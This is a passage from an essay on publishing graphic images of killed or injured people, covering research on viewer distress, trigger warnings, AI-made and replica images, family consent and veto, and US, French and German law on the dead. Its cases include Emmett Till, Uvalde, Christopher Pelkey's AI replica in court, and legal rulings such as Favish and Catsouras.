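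Heavy viewing was also associated with more stress than direct exposure to the bombing, about 16 points compared with 6. This is less surprising given that the researchers counted respondents as directly exposed if somebody close to them had been at the site, and only about 53 of the 4,675 had been at or near it themselves. The hours are also rough, because Holman and colleagues added together time spent on television, radio, print, online news and social media. Time spent scrolling through a phone in front of the television therefore counted twice, and some totals reached 33 hours a day.

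Hours of coverage are also a poor measure of exposure to graphic pictures, since much of the coverage showed reporters talking. The group therefore returned to the same sample in *Media Exposure to Collective Trauma, Mental Health, and Functioning* (2020) and looked at how often people had seen bloody images. People who had seen more had more acute stress and, six months after the bombing, more post-traumatic symptoms, more fear of terrorism and more difficulty in daily life. The link held when the researchers compared people with similar hours of viewing, so this is the survey evidence closest to what editors worry about.

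Surveys like these can't establish that the pictures caused the distress, because frightened people may seek out the news. Holman and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that each increases the other. *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress* (Thompson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reported such a cycle among 4,165 people over three years. People who followed more coverage of the Boston bombing tended to have more symptoms six months later, and people with more symptoms tended to worry more about the future two years after the attack. Those who worried more then tended to follow more coverage of the 2016 Pulse nightclub shooting in Orlando and to report more stress after it. The correlation between hours of bombing coverage and later symptoms was 0.33, so hours of coverage accounted for about 11% of the variation in symptoms.

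By contrast, *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* (2019) found that people reported less distress in periods with more coverage of the marathon bombing than in periods with less. That result was not statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. People also startled less at threats in the periods with more coverage, and that result remained significant. Coverage of a bombing includes stories of rescue and recovery, which may comfort people, so a finding about coverage in general does not necessarily apply to a photo of a wound.

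Redmond's experiment randomly assigned students to clips, so its results don't depend on who chooses to watch. Students who saw graphic footage had more distress and fear than those who watched commentators. An earlier version with 112 students was too small to distinguish the four groups, but a comparison of graphic clips with the rest gave a result in the same direction. These short-term reactions among students make it likely that graphic pictures contribute to the distress found in the surveys, but how much of the lasting harm the pictures cause remains unclear.

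Some people are affected more than others. Five days after the Pulse shooting, which took place on Latin night at a gay club, the Irvine group found more acute stress among gay, bisexual and transgender people and among Hispanic people, partly because they had followed more of the coverage. People who resemble the victims may feel least able to avoid it.

### Whether warnings help

Holman and colleagues recommended in 2014 that broadcasters warn viewers before showing gruesome images. Experiments since then have found little evidence that warnings reduce distress. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* (2025) describes six experiments in which Sanson and colleagues warned some participants before exposing them to upsetting material, then measured their mood, intrusive thoughts and avoidance. The warnings were neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful. Victoria Bridgland and colleagues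 pooled a dozen studies in a 2023 meta-analysis and found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand without reducing their distress afterwards.

It is also unclear how many people use a warning to look away. The meta-analysis did not find that warnings reliably led people to avoid the material, and in some conditions they may have made people more likely to look. An editor can defend a warning as a courtesy to readers who already know they don't want to see blood, but a warning is a poor reason for publishing a picture that would otherwise be too graphic.

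### Survivors and bereaved families

The evidence on survivors and relatives consists of interviews, panels and individual cases, and much of the research comes from Philadelphia. In "Like I'm a nobody", a 2023 interview study by the trauma surgeon Jessica Beard and colleagues, gunshot survivors said that news reports about them made them feel dehumanised. Some worried about their safety when a report named the hospital treating them.

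*Defining harmful news reporting on community firearm violence* (2024) surveyed a panel of 21 people, including some with personal experience of gun violence, in successive rounds to find where they agreed. Almost all the panel (95%) thought that graphic content could severely harm news audiences, and the panel also rated it as severely harmful to the injured person and the community. Some panellists saw value in making the public aware of gun violence but feared that the pictures would add to the trauma of survivors and bereaved families. The study recorded informed opinion and did not measure how many people suffer harm.

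Gunshot survivors object to more than blood in news coverage. *Public health framing of firearm violence on local television news in Philadelphia* (2024) found that reports on single shootings contained an average of three elements that survivors had identified as harmful. *Examining disparities in harmful reporting on community firearm violence in Philadelphia* (2026), a later study of clips about individual victims, found that the most common faults included leaving out the injured person's own perspective and giving the number of gunshot wounds. Only 6.1% of the victims appeared in a clip that discussed causes, trends or solutions. Blurring wounds would not correct most of these faults.

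Bereaved families differ on whether the public should see pictures of victims. After the Islamic State group posted a video of the murder of the American journalist James Foley in 2014, his cousin Kelly Foley asked people on Twitter not to watch or share it. About a quarter of Americans watched at least part of one of the group's beheading videos, according to a survey that Redmond helped to run. Some groups that represent victims of mass shootings, however, want the public to see graphic pictures, in the hope of ending gun violence. The photo of Alan Kurdi went around the world, and the next year, after more than 2,500 further deaths at sea, his father said the boy had "died for nothing".

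Such testimony is good evidence that pictures can hurt relatives, because the relatives are describing their own distress. It does not reliably show how often this happens or how long it lasts, because researchers have not followed a large sample of bereaved families the way the Irvine group has followed viewers.

### Real and AI-made pictures

Holman and colleagues' 2024 review lists as an open question whether people respond the same way to real and AI-generated images of violence. An older experiment in the review provides some indirect evidence. Researchers showed participants gory photographs, some with false Hollywood copyright notices that made them look like film stills. Men rated the pictures as less negative when they thought the images were fake, while women rated them as equally negative either way.

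Newer work suggests that AI-made pictures can be as upsetting as photographs. In *Beyond traditional stimuli* (2026), Chiu, Sou and colleagues generated scenes that included road accidents, injury and blood, and had volunteers, mostly students in the first study, rate them. People reacted more strongly to more negative pictures, as they do with the standard photographs that psychologists use. But the researchers compared their ratings with published ones and did not show the same people real photographs of the same scenes. In *AI can generate images that are just as effective* (2026), Dolan describes another study in which generated pictures stirred specific emotions about as well as photographs did.

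The most informative experiments are about climate disasters. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) showed 1,494 people an appeal with or without a realistic AI image of a fire, flood or hurricane. The image increased fear, sadness and similar feelings by almost the same amount whether people took it for a photo, suspected AI or read a label saying it was AI-generated (1.07, 1.10 and 1.11 points). But people who suspected or knew it was AI-generated trusted the sender less, and those who suspected it without a label were also less willing to make sacrifices for the climate.

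Empathy with a particular person may be easier to weaken than fear or sadness. In three experiments by Luis Arango and colleagues, people who knew that AI had generated a child's face in a charity appeal felt less empathy and were less inclined to donate. Charities have met the same resistance in practice. Researchers at the University of East Anglia examined 171 AI-generated campaign images and more than 400 public comments, and warned that such pictures could damage trust in the charities that use them.

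None of these experiments used an edited photo of a real victim, which combines features of both kinds of picture. The person and the death are real, so viewers can't reassure themselves that nobody suffered, and a label saying "AI" gives the victim's relatives little comfort. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), belief in what an image implied fell by a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation when the image was labeled, and the stated likelihood of sharing it fell somewhat less. The experiments didn't test whether labels also reduce distress.

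Suspicion of AI can also spread to genuine photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photo or a matching AI image. Many people who saw the real photo thought it was synthetic. This belief reduced both demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, even when the photo was authentic. A newspaper that prints a genuine picture of a killing therefore risks readers dismissing it as fake.

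## Who can give consent for a person who has been killed or injured?

When a person has died or cannot decide, for example because they are unconscious, editors turn to close relatives for permission to use a photograph. This is called family consent. Under press codes, editors are expected to treat relatives with care, but most codes leave the decision to publish with the editor.

### What editors owe the relatives

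Under Clause 6 of the British Editors' Code, journalists may not photograph a child under 16 on a matter involving the child's welfare unless a parent with custody or another responsible adult consents. Only an exceptional public interest overrides this rule. For pictures of a child who has died, parents mostly have to rely on Clause 4, on grief, which requires sensitive handling but not consent.

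Under a third approach, set out in Ofcom's rules, British broadcasters making a programme about a past crime or other trauma should, as far as practicable, tell surviving victims and the immediate families of the dead about their plans. This applies even if the material is already public, and it covers dramatised reconstructions as well as factual programmes. The family can object, but the broadcaster doesn't need its permission.

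Editors sometimes do more than any code requires. In November 2023 *The New York Times* published part of a photograph of six Palestinian children killed by an Israeli airstrike, lying under a white sheet in a Gaza morgue. The paper said it withheld the full picture because it could not reach the families for consent, according to Farhi in *Washington Post publishes photos from mass shootings, draws mixed reaction*. Four years earlier it had kept its picture of the Nairobi dead online despite protests. Waiting for consent treats foreign families more like American ones. But families in a war zone are the hardest to reach, so a strict consent rule would keep many deaths there out of view.

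### A mother who wanted the picture seen

In August 1955 two white men in Mississippi abducted and murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy from Chicago who was visiting relatives. His body came home in a sealed coffin, and his mother, Mamie Till-Mobley, insisted on opening it. She turned down the undertaker's offer to touch up his face, held an open-casket funeral and let the Black press photograph her son. Tens of thousands of people filed past. *Jet* magazine and the *Chicago Defender* printed pictures of the body, while most white-owned newspapers did not. An all-white jury acquitted the two men that September, and a few months later they admitted the killing to *Look* magazine. Many civil rights activists later said the photographs had brought them into the movement.

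The reasons for deferring to the family are unusually clear in Emmett Till's case. His father was dead, officials in Mississippi had wanted a quick burial, and nobody suspected his mother, Mamie Till-Mobley. Editors who relied only on their own sense of taste would have left the picture out, as most did. But the case shows only that a relative's permission can justify publishing a terrible picture. If Till-Mobley had refused, the public would have had just as much reason to see what the killers had done, and an editor with the photograph would have had a much harder decision.

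Mamie Till-Mobley's permission also covered particular pictures, which showed her son's face as it was. In 2017 the Whitney Museum in New York exhibited *Open Casket*, a painting by the white artist Dana Schutz based on photographs of Emmett Till's body. Protesters asked the museum to take it down, arguing that Schutz was using Black suffering as raw material. Schutz replied that the painting came from empathy with Till's mother, who had died in 2003 and could not be asked. The question of consent is more acute when a user asks an image-editing model to repair Till's face, because the result would undo his mother's explicit choice to show his injuries.

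### How *The Washington Post* consulted families

In November 2023 *The Washington Post* published "Terror on Repeat", a report with photographs and video from 11 mass shootings by people armed with AR-15-style rifles. The newspaper filed more than 30 requests for official records, and the authorities rejected most of them. It separately obtained police evidence from the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers.

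The paper then approached many bereaved relatives, especially parents, and talked to community leaders and advocates on different sides. Some relatives were open to letting it show the bodies. Sally Buzbee, then the executive editor, told Poynter that this would have gone too far, because the paper wanted people to look at the pictures "and not recoil". Only one published photograph shows bodies. It was taken from far away at the Las Vegas concert shooting, and nobody in it is recognisable. The *Post* also tried the report on a test audience, added detailed warnings and told families before publishing it.

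The published pictures were still brutal. One of the ten from Uvalde showed 13 body bags in a school corridor. The San Antonio Current reported that Kimberly Garcia, whose daughter died there, wrote online two days before publication that "these people can't seem to let our loved ones rest in peace", and later begged the public not to read or share the report. Fred Guttenberg, whose 14-year-old daughter died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, called the photos unnecessary and traumatic. But Brett Cross, who lost a 10-year-old boy at Uvalde, hoped the pictures would be "a gut punch" that made people demand change.

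The *Post* printed pictures that some relatives hated and held back pictures that others would have allowed. Buzbee said the goal was for no family to feel that the paper wasn't listening. Consulting relatives before publication gives them a chance to stay offline when the pictures appear, and editors can learn things about a victim that aren't in a police file. It also gives opponents time to organise. Dallas Observer's *Did the Washington Post Go Too Far in Publishing Bloody Photos* quotes one appeal, made before publication and presented as damage control, that asked people in capital letters not to share the article.

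Relatives often consent because they expect the picture to change something. Editors should be honest with them about the odds, since a parent who agrees in the hope of a new gun law cannot take the picture back if none passes. Jessica Fishman, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who has written a book on how the media show death, told Farhi that the evidence didn't support the idea that such photos bring political change. She also doubted that they do the public serious emotional harm, which fits poorly with the experiments on short-term distress.

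### Should relatives have a veto?

Relatives have a strong claim to a say in how a victim is depicted. A picture of a murdered child may upset a stranger for an evening, but the child's parents may come across it for the rest of their lives. The killer has already denied them a say in what happened to their child, and a newspaper that ignores their wishes does something similar on a smaller scale. They also usually know better than an editor what the dead person would have wanted.

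Relatives are less reliable judges of what a victim would have wanted than they may seem. When patients cannot speak for themselves, doctors ask relatives what the patient would choose, which may differ from what the relatives want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies that compared such guesses with the patients' own answers, and found that relatives and other stand-ins were right 68% of the time. Few families have discussed pictures of a violent death, so their guesses about those are unlikely to be better.

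Some people leave instructions. Students at Columbine High School in Colorado, where two pupils killed 13 people in 1999, started a campaign 20 years later to have images of their bodies shared publicly if they were shot dead. Such a wish should count for more than a relative's guess, and the public seems to agree about digital replicas. In a survey published in 2024, the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 Americans about a woman in her twenties who had died in an accident. Recreating her digitally was acceptable to 58% of them if she had agreed to it beforehand, but to only 3% if she had objected.

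If families have a veto, the policy also needs to define which relatives hold it, because they may disagree. At Uvalde, Garcia and Cross were relatives of different victims in the same pictures and wanted different outcomes, so any rule would have overruled one of them. If one objection is enough, an estranged cousin can block a photograph that the victim's mother wants published. If the closest relative decides, someone has to establish who that is. Farhi described Cross as the boy's uncle and guardian, while the San Antonio Current called the boy Cross's son. A newsroom can resolve that discrepancy with a phone call or two, but settling a dispute between separated parents would take more.

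A victim's closest relative is sometimes the killer. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that partners or family members killed about 51,100 women and girls in 2023, some 60% of all women and girls killed intentionally that year. In May 2012 Mick Philpott wept at a police press conference in Derby, five days after a house fire killed six children in his family. The next year a jury found that he had helped to start it. In the first days after a death, when editors make most of their decisions, they often cannot tell whether a relative is a mourner or a suspect. A husband who had killed his wife could use a veto to keep a photo of her old bruises out of the papers, or use the power to consent to authorise a touching video of her.

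Families can also come under pressure. Amnesty International reported in December 2022 that the Iranian authorities had coerced the relatives of children killed in protests into silence. Where a government is responsible for the death, it can end up controlling the family's veto.

Most of these objections concern genuine photographs, which can contain evidence the public needs. They are much weaker against a veto over invented pictures. If a mother stops a stranger from making a clip of her dead son dancing, the public loses no record, and even a suspect who blocked such a clip would do little damage. Permission raises a separate problem, because a relative may approve a replica that shows something false about the dead.

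Injured people, unlike the dead, may recover and answer for themselves. The SPJ's 2014 code asked journalists for heightened sensitivity towards people unable to give consent, but it is often hard to notice when someone is unable. In 1990 two journalists from the *Sunday Sport* got into the London hospital room of the actor Gorden Kaye, who had severe head injuries from an accident, and photographed and interviewed him. The paper said Kaye had agreed. Doctors said he was in no state to agree to anything, and about 15 minutes later he had no memory of the visit.

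If a patient is likely to recover, an editor can wait for their consent or use a picture that doesn't identify them. Waiting is impractical for breaking news, and a child may need years to form a view, which their parents may be unable to predict. Phan Thi Kim Phuc was nine in 1972 when the AP photographed her running naked and burned from a napalm attack in Vietnam. In a 2022 essay for *The New York Times*, she wrote that she had resented the picture as she grew up but had come to value it. She also argued that Americans should face images of the carnage in school shootings, however unbearable.

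### Christopher Pelkey's replica in court

Relatives have usually had to decide whether to release an existing picture, but they can now make a new one. In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, who was unarmed, after Pelkey walked towards Horcasitas's car at a stoplight in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which a digital replica of her brother addressed the court.

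Wales wrote every word the replica spoke. It said at the start that AI had recreated Pelkey from his picture and voice profile, and it called itself a true representation of who he was. It also said that it believed in forgiveness and told Horcasitas that in another life the two might have been friends. According to The Akron Legal News, which carried the AP's report, Wales thought of letting her brother speak for himself after struggling to work out what he would say. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), she says she meant the video to sway the judge.

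Few people checked the replica before the hearing. Wales's husband made the video. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, heard about it the night before and hesitated because she knew of no precedent in Arizona, but changed her mind when she saw it. In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), Wales said that her family, like the judge, first saw it in the courtroom. If so, the family's consent was the decision of one sister and her husband, though none of the reports mentions a relative who objected.

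The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and added that he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He then imposed a sentence of 10.5 years, the most the law allowed in the circumstances. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing. Horcasitas had not objected at the time, so he had to show a fundamental error, a more demanding test than usual. The three judges compared the video with photographs shown at sentencing in an earlier Arizona murder case, *State v. Rose*, of a dead police officer's children at the graveside. Those photographs had come close to the limit of what is fair to a defendant, but they recorded a real moment. The court allowed the real footage of Pelkey in the video for a similar reason.

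The judges wrote that the replica showed Pelkey's thoughts as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". The state had argued that it was reliable because the siblings were close, because it reflected what Wales believed Pelkey would have said, and because it matched a statement that Pelkey had once written and that his brother read out in court. The judges were not persuaded. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes them as saying that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between a family's belief about the victim and the victim's own voice.

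The video's opening disclosure told viewers that a computer had made the face, but the replica still presented the sister's words as the dead man's own, and the court held that no disclaimer could cure this. The judges understandably could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, since the replica spoke of forgiveness and the sentence was the longest available. They relied on Lang's remarks to conclude that the video had played a part and that the sentencing was therefore fundamentally unfair.

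People had disagreed about the video before the ruling. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought its value outweighed the prejudice in this case, though not necessarily in others, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued on appeal that the defence had no meaningful chance to rebut the video, and that the same words would have carried less authority if a relative had read them aloud. Wales said she had only wanted to humanise her brother, and asked where the victim's rights were.

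Under the judges' reasoning, Wales can describe her brother to the court, and she plans to read the same script aloud at the new sentencing. She can't present a video in which he appears to say it. The decision protects a defendant's right to a fair hearing and comes from one state's intermediate court, so it doesn't stop a family from posting such a video online. But the distinction between describing the dead and speaking as them is also useful outside courtrooms, because relatives who can honestly report what they believe about the dead still don't know what the dead would say.

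### Joaquin Oliver's interview

Manuel and Patricia Oliver, whose son Joaquin was 17 when the Parkland gunman killed him, have gone further. They campaign for gun control, and in 2020 they released a video in which a replica of Joaquin urged people to vote. In February 2024 their group helped to launch the Shotline, which phoned members of Congress with AI versions of the voices of people killed by guns. One voice was that of Uziyah Garcia, the Uvalde boy whom Cross had raised and whose family had separately made the same decision as the Olivers.

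In August 2025, on what would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday, the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta published an interview with an AI version of Joaquin. His parents wanted and approved the interview. Software animated an old photograph, and a language model trained on material Joaquin had left behind wrote the answers. The AI version gave general replies about gun violence and safer schools in a slightly mechanical voice.

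Many viewers found the interview grotesque. Some asked why a journalist would question a machine when survivors of the same shooting were alive and willing to talk. Manuel Oliver answered that he knew the AI was not his son and could not bring him back, but that hearing the voice comforted him. He thought people upset by the AI should be more upset that someone had shot Joaquin at school.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that the parents were disrespectful, but a weaker answer to the complaint about journalism. Wales chose each sentence that her brother's replica spoke, whereas nobody, including Joaquin and his parents, chose the exact words in Acosta's interview. An interview also implies that the person answering has something to tell. The Olivers could consent to the use of their son's face and voice and to the campaign's message, but they could not make the answers his. A journalist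 who presents those answers as an interview is responsible for doing so, whatever the family has agreed to.

### Dr King's estate and everybody else

When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, it required living people to opt in before others could use their likeness, but it let users generate historical figures freely. Users soon made videos, many of them mocking, of Martin Luther King Jr. and Malcolm X, who were both assassinated. King's daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that the company had paused videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI said that depicting historical figures involved strong free speech interests, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Representatives or estate owners could ask OpenAI to exclude a person from Sora.

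This gave families something close to the veto that newspapers refuse them. It worked as an opt-out, so users could make the videos until somebody with authority complained. King's estate was well placed to complain because it has managed his image and speeches for decades, it has lawyers, and journalists report its objections.

The family of a person killed in an ordinary robbery has none of these things. A murdered teenager rarely leaves a will or an organisation that licenses her picture, and the rights that relatives can enforce in court vary by state. The policy OpenAI announced in October 2025 was framed around public figures. By contrast, the SPJ's 2014 code of journalism ethics recognised that private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than public figures do.

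Drew Crecente's case shows how a private family can discover that a victim's likeness has been used and what it can do about it. His daughter Jennifer was 18 when her former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In October 2024, a Google alert for her name led Crecente to a chatbot with her name and yearbook photo on Character.AI, a service where users create characters to talk to. He complained to the company, and his brother, a well-known video game journalist, posted about it to a large following. Character.AI removed the bot, saying that it broke the rules against impersonation. The family had a way to get the bot removed, but it depended on Crecente still monitoring his daughter's name 18 years after her death, and perhaps on his brother's audience.

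An older precedent included private families. In August 2014, after strangers sent doctored pictures to the daughter of the actor Robin Williams following his death, Twitter began accepting requests from immediate relatives to remove images of dead people. The policy covered pictures from the moment of critical injury onwards, and Twitter could refuse requests if the material was newsworthy. It would not have covered a fake made from a wedding portrait or any picture that had not yet been posted.

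Stopping such pictures before anyone makes them is harder. Blocking King's name works reasonably well because users have to ask for him by name, but someone editing a private victim's portrait can upload the photo without typing a name. The provider would have to recognise the picture itself. StopNCII, a British-run service for people whose intimate images others have shared, offers a partial model. The person's own device computes a digital fingerprint of the picture, and the service passes only the fingerprint to participating companies, which look for copies. Bereaved parents could register a school portrait in the same way. The fingerprint would miss a different photo of the same child, and catching that would require face recognition, which means giving a company the child's facial data. Someone would also have to confirm that whoever registers the picture is a relative, has the rest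 of the family's agreement, and is not a police suspect in the killing.

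## What does the law protect after a person has died?

Under press codes, editors should treat bereaved relatives with care, but relatives can force a picture out of circulation only if they have a right that a court will enforce. In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, courts generally don't recognise wrongs against the dead, so relatives have to show that they were wronged themselves. French and German law protects the dignity of the dead more directly. Several legislatures have also passed or proposed laws on digital replicas, though some of these protect only performers or people whose likeness had commercial value.

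### Why most claims end at death

Defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation, and privacy law compensates them for exposure of their private life. Common-law courts treat both as injuries that only the injured person can sue over, so relatives generally cannot sue over what is published about someone after their death. A dead person cannot feel humiliated or lose a job over a lie. If relatives could sue, any descendant who disliked a biography could take its author to court, and the author would have to prove the truth without the person who knew it best.

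*Catsouras v. Dep't of California High. Patrol* (2010), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes an earlier suit by the children of the actor Errol Flynn over a book that, by their account, called their father a Nazi spy and a homosexual. Their defamation claim failed because the book had not defamed the children themselves, and their privacy claim failed because their father's right to privacy ended when he died. English law is stricter in one respect. Under a 1934 statute, most legal claims pass to a dead person's estate but defamation claims do not, so a newspaper can escape a libel suit if the person it libelled dies before judgment.

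The rule can be hard on families of murder victims. In 1991 a fellow pupil stabbed 16-year-old Diane Watson to death in Glasgow. Her parents said later articles wrongly portrayed her as a bully, but they could not sue. Her brother killed himself the next year, and the parents campaigned for decades to let families bring such claims. Scotland rewrote its defamation law in 2021 without giving them that right.

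### Photographs of the dead in American courts

American relatives have had more success in court over pictures of a body. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* (2004), concerned Vincent Foster, deputy counsel to President Clinton, whose body police found in a park near Washington in 1993. Five government investigations concluded that he had killed himself. Allan Favish, a lawyer who doubted that conclusion, requested ten photographs of the scene under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. The act lets agencies withhold law-enforcement records if releasing them could unjustifiably invade personal privacy. Favish argued that this protected only people whose own details appeared in the records.

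All nine justices disagreed with Favish. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rules for "Survivor Privacy" in Favish* (2004), they relied on the family's peace of mind, not on any interest of Foster's that survived his death. His sister had told the courts that a photograph leaked earlier gave her nightmares. The family's claim succeeded even though Foster had held high office and other pictures of the scene were public. Favish's appeal to the public interest also failed, because he had only suspicions. A person who wants such records to expose official wrongdoing must have evidence that would persuade a reasonable person that it might have happened.

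The *Favish* ruling settles which pictures the government has to release, but it does not stop a newspaper or a stranger from publishing a picture they already have. The Court also said that the common law had long given families some control over images of their dead, and lower courts have built on that.

The *Catsouras* judges did so six years later. Nicole Catsouras, 18, died in a car crash in California on 31 October 2006. According to her family, two California Highway Patrol officers emailed nine photographs of her decapitated body to friends and relatives as a Halloween shock. More than 2,500 websites posted the pictures. Strangers then taunted the family, and one sent her father a photograph with a message written as if she were alive. The trial judge dismissed the family's case, ruling that the officers owed them no duty.

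The California Court of Appeal reversed most of that decision because it distinguished pictures of a person's body from pictures of the person's life. Earlier cases, including the Flynn children's, had dealt with books, films, articles and photographs about someone's life. A picture of a person's dead body can exist only after the person has died, so publishing it can hurt only the living. The judges let the family sue the officers for invasion of privacy, negligence and deliberately causing emotional distress. The Highway Patrol settled in 2012 for about $2.4 million.

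The judges stressed that nobody had raised press freedom and that the emails served no public interest. They also had to assume at that stage that the family's account was true. The distress claim required outrageous conduct that was either aimed at the person suing or happened in that person's presence. The family's claim met this test because it alleged that the officers had meant to hurt them. Someone who posts a cruel picture without thinking of the relatives would be harder to sue.

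This reasoning does not fit altered pictures well. Suppose somebody turns a murdered girl's school portrait into a picture of her corpse. The court's reason for allowing a claim still applies, because only the living can suffer from the picture. But that claim was for revealing private facts, and the wounds in this picture are invented. The usual claim for a false portrayal would have belonged to the girl, who can no longer bring it.

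The third American case established a constitutional right for parents, but the mother who brought it received no damages. Brenda Marsh's two-year-old son, Phillip Buell, died of a head injury in 1983, and a jury convicted her boyfriend of murder. Almost two decades later, a court set the conviction aside. Jay Coulter, the original prosecutor, had photocopied 16 autopsy photographs of Phillip and kept one as a memento after he retired. He gave a copy to a newspaper and a television station, with a memorandum titled "What Really Happened to Phillip Buell?"

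In *Marsh v. County of San Diego* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, became the first court to hold that the US Constitution protects a parent's control over images of a dead child "against unwarranted public exploitation by the government". According to FindLaw's *Marsh v. County of San Diego* (2012), the parent, Marsh, lost because the defendant, Coulter, had sent the photograph as a private citizen. Coulter also had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The right therefore restricts the police and the coroner, but not a private person who uses an image-editing model.

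A California statute that the Marsh judges examined forbids anyone to make a copy "of any kind" of a coroner's photograph of a body, with exceptions for criminal cases, law enforcement, medical teaching and research, and court orders. This would arguably cover uploading an autopsy photograph to an image model, since the upload makes a copy, but the statute would not cover a bystander's picture of the same body.

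Free speech law further limits relatives' legal claims. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of a small church had picketed a marine's funeral with hateful signs, and a jury had awarded his father damages. The US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the father could not collect them. The Constitution protected the signs, however much they hurt him, because they addressed matters of public concern and were displayed in a public place.

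### Dignity in French law

Until June 2000, France banned photographs of murder scenes and pictures of several other serious crimes. Parliament then replaced the ban with a narrower offence. It is now a crime to distribute, by any means, a reproduction of the circumstances of a crime if this gravely harms a victim's dignity and the victim has not agreed. The maximum fine is €15,000.

The French justice minister confirmed in 2006, in a reply printed with Zumkeller's *Question écrite n° 54343*, that prosecutors can pursue the offence only if the victim complains. A murdered person cannot complain, and in *Amendement n° CL89* (2017), National Assembly members Larsonneur and Gouffier-Cha reported that courts had turned away bereaved families for this reason. They proposed extending the offence to victims "whether alive or not", but withdrew the amendment.

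Families of the dead therefore go to the civil courts, where a judge can issue an urgent order within a day. They rely on Article 9 of the Civil Code, which protects private life, and Article 16, which forbids any violation of a person's dignity. Neither article bans all pictures of victims. In 2001 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled for *Paris Match* in a case brought by a woman whom the magazine had pictured after the 1995 bombing at the Saint-Michel station in Paris. The court held that the press may publish images of people caught up in an event as long as it respects human dignity (*N° 98-23.471*, 2001).

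Two French disputes about photographs of murder victims reached the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the convention protects private and family life, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. In both cases a publisher complained that French judges had violated its freedom of expression.

The earlier dispute began on 6 February 1998, when gunmen shot Claude Erignac, the prefect of Corsica (the French state's chief representative there). *Paris Match* printed a two-page colour photograph of his body in the street. His widow and children asked a judge to seize the magazine. The judge considered seizure disproportionate and instead ordered the magazine to print a notice about the family's distress. An appeal court softened the notice to say that the family had not consented to the picture and considered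 it an intrusion into their private life.

In *Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the order to print a notice by five votes to two. The majority took into account that the magazine came out thirteen days after the murder and ten after the funeral, and that the family had expressly objected. It also reasoned that the violence of the death should have made the journalists more cautious, and that the notice was the lightest penalty available.

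Judge Loucaides, one of the dissenters, thought the majority had in effect given relatives a veto. He argued that people could block the news of any murder or earthquake by saying it hurt their feelings, and that in this case the killers, not the photographer, had caused the trauma. Judge Vajić argued that the first murder of a prefect since 1943 was plainly a matter of public interest, and that the picture showed only a blurred, dark mass. The worry about a veto is reasonable, because the majority hardly asked whether the photograph gave readers any information they needed. But the family did not get a veto, since the magazine stayed on sale with the picture in it.

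The victim in the later case was not a public figure. In January 2006 a gang kidnapped Ilan Halimi, a 23-year-old Jewish man, and sent his family a ransom photograph of him bound, with his face wrapped in tape and a pistol at his temple. The gang tortured him for 24 days, and he died on the way to hospital. In 2009, as 27 people stood trial behind closed doors, the magazine *Choc* printed the photograph on its cover and four times inside, and Halimi's mother and sisters went to court over it.

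The first judge ordered *Choc* off the shelves. The appeal court let it stay on sale, with the article and the other photographs intact, if the publisher blacked out all five copies of the picture. The publisher also had to pay €20,000 to the mother and €10,000 to each sister. In *Société de Conception de Presse et d'Édition c. France* (2016), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of press freedom. The judges reasoned that Halimi's torturers had taken the picture to extort money, that nobody had meant the public to see it, and that a brief showing on television had not made it public. The three years since his death might have weakened the family's case, but publication coincided with the trial they had to face.

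Neither Strasbourg ruling requires every country to ban such pictures. The court held that France was entitled to act, and other states may strike a different balance. Tomlinson (2016), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Société de Conception de Presse v France*, pointed out that the court assumed without analysis that Article 8 protected the victim's mother and sisters.

French judges again treated pictures separately from the story around them in a case about the Nice attack of July 2016, when an attacker drove a lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people. A year later *Paris Match* published security-camera images of the attack, and the Paris prosecutor asked a court to take the issue off sale. The court allowed the issue to stay on sale but forbade the magazine to republish the images, according to the BBC's *Nice attack* (2017). Larsonneur and Gouffier-Cha write that the ban covered two pictures,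 which the judges thought added nothing to what the public was entitled to know.

### Germany's offence of exposing the dead

Germany protects the dead through criminal as well as civil law. Since January 2021, section 201a of its Criminal Code has punished anyone who, without authority, makes or transmits an image that displays a dead person in a grossly offensive way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Lawmakers aimed the provision mainly at onlookers who film bodies at road accidents. The section also covers people who pass such an image on, and separately forbids sharing an image that could seriously damage a dead person's reputation.

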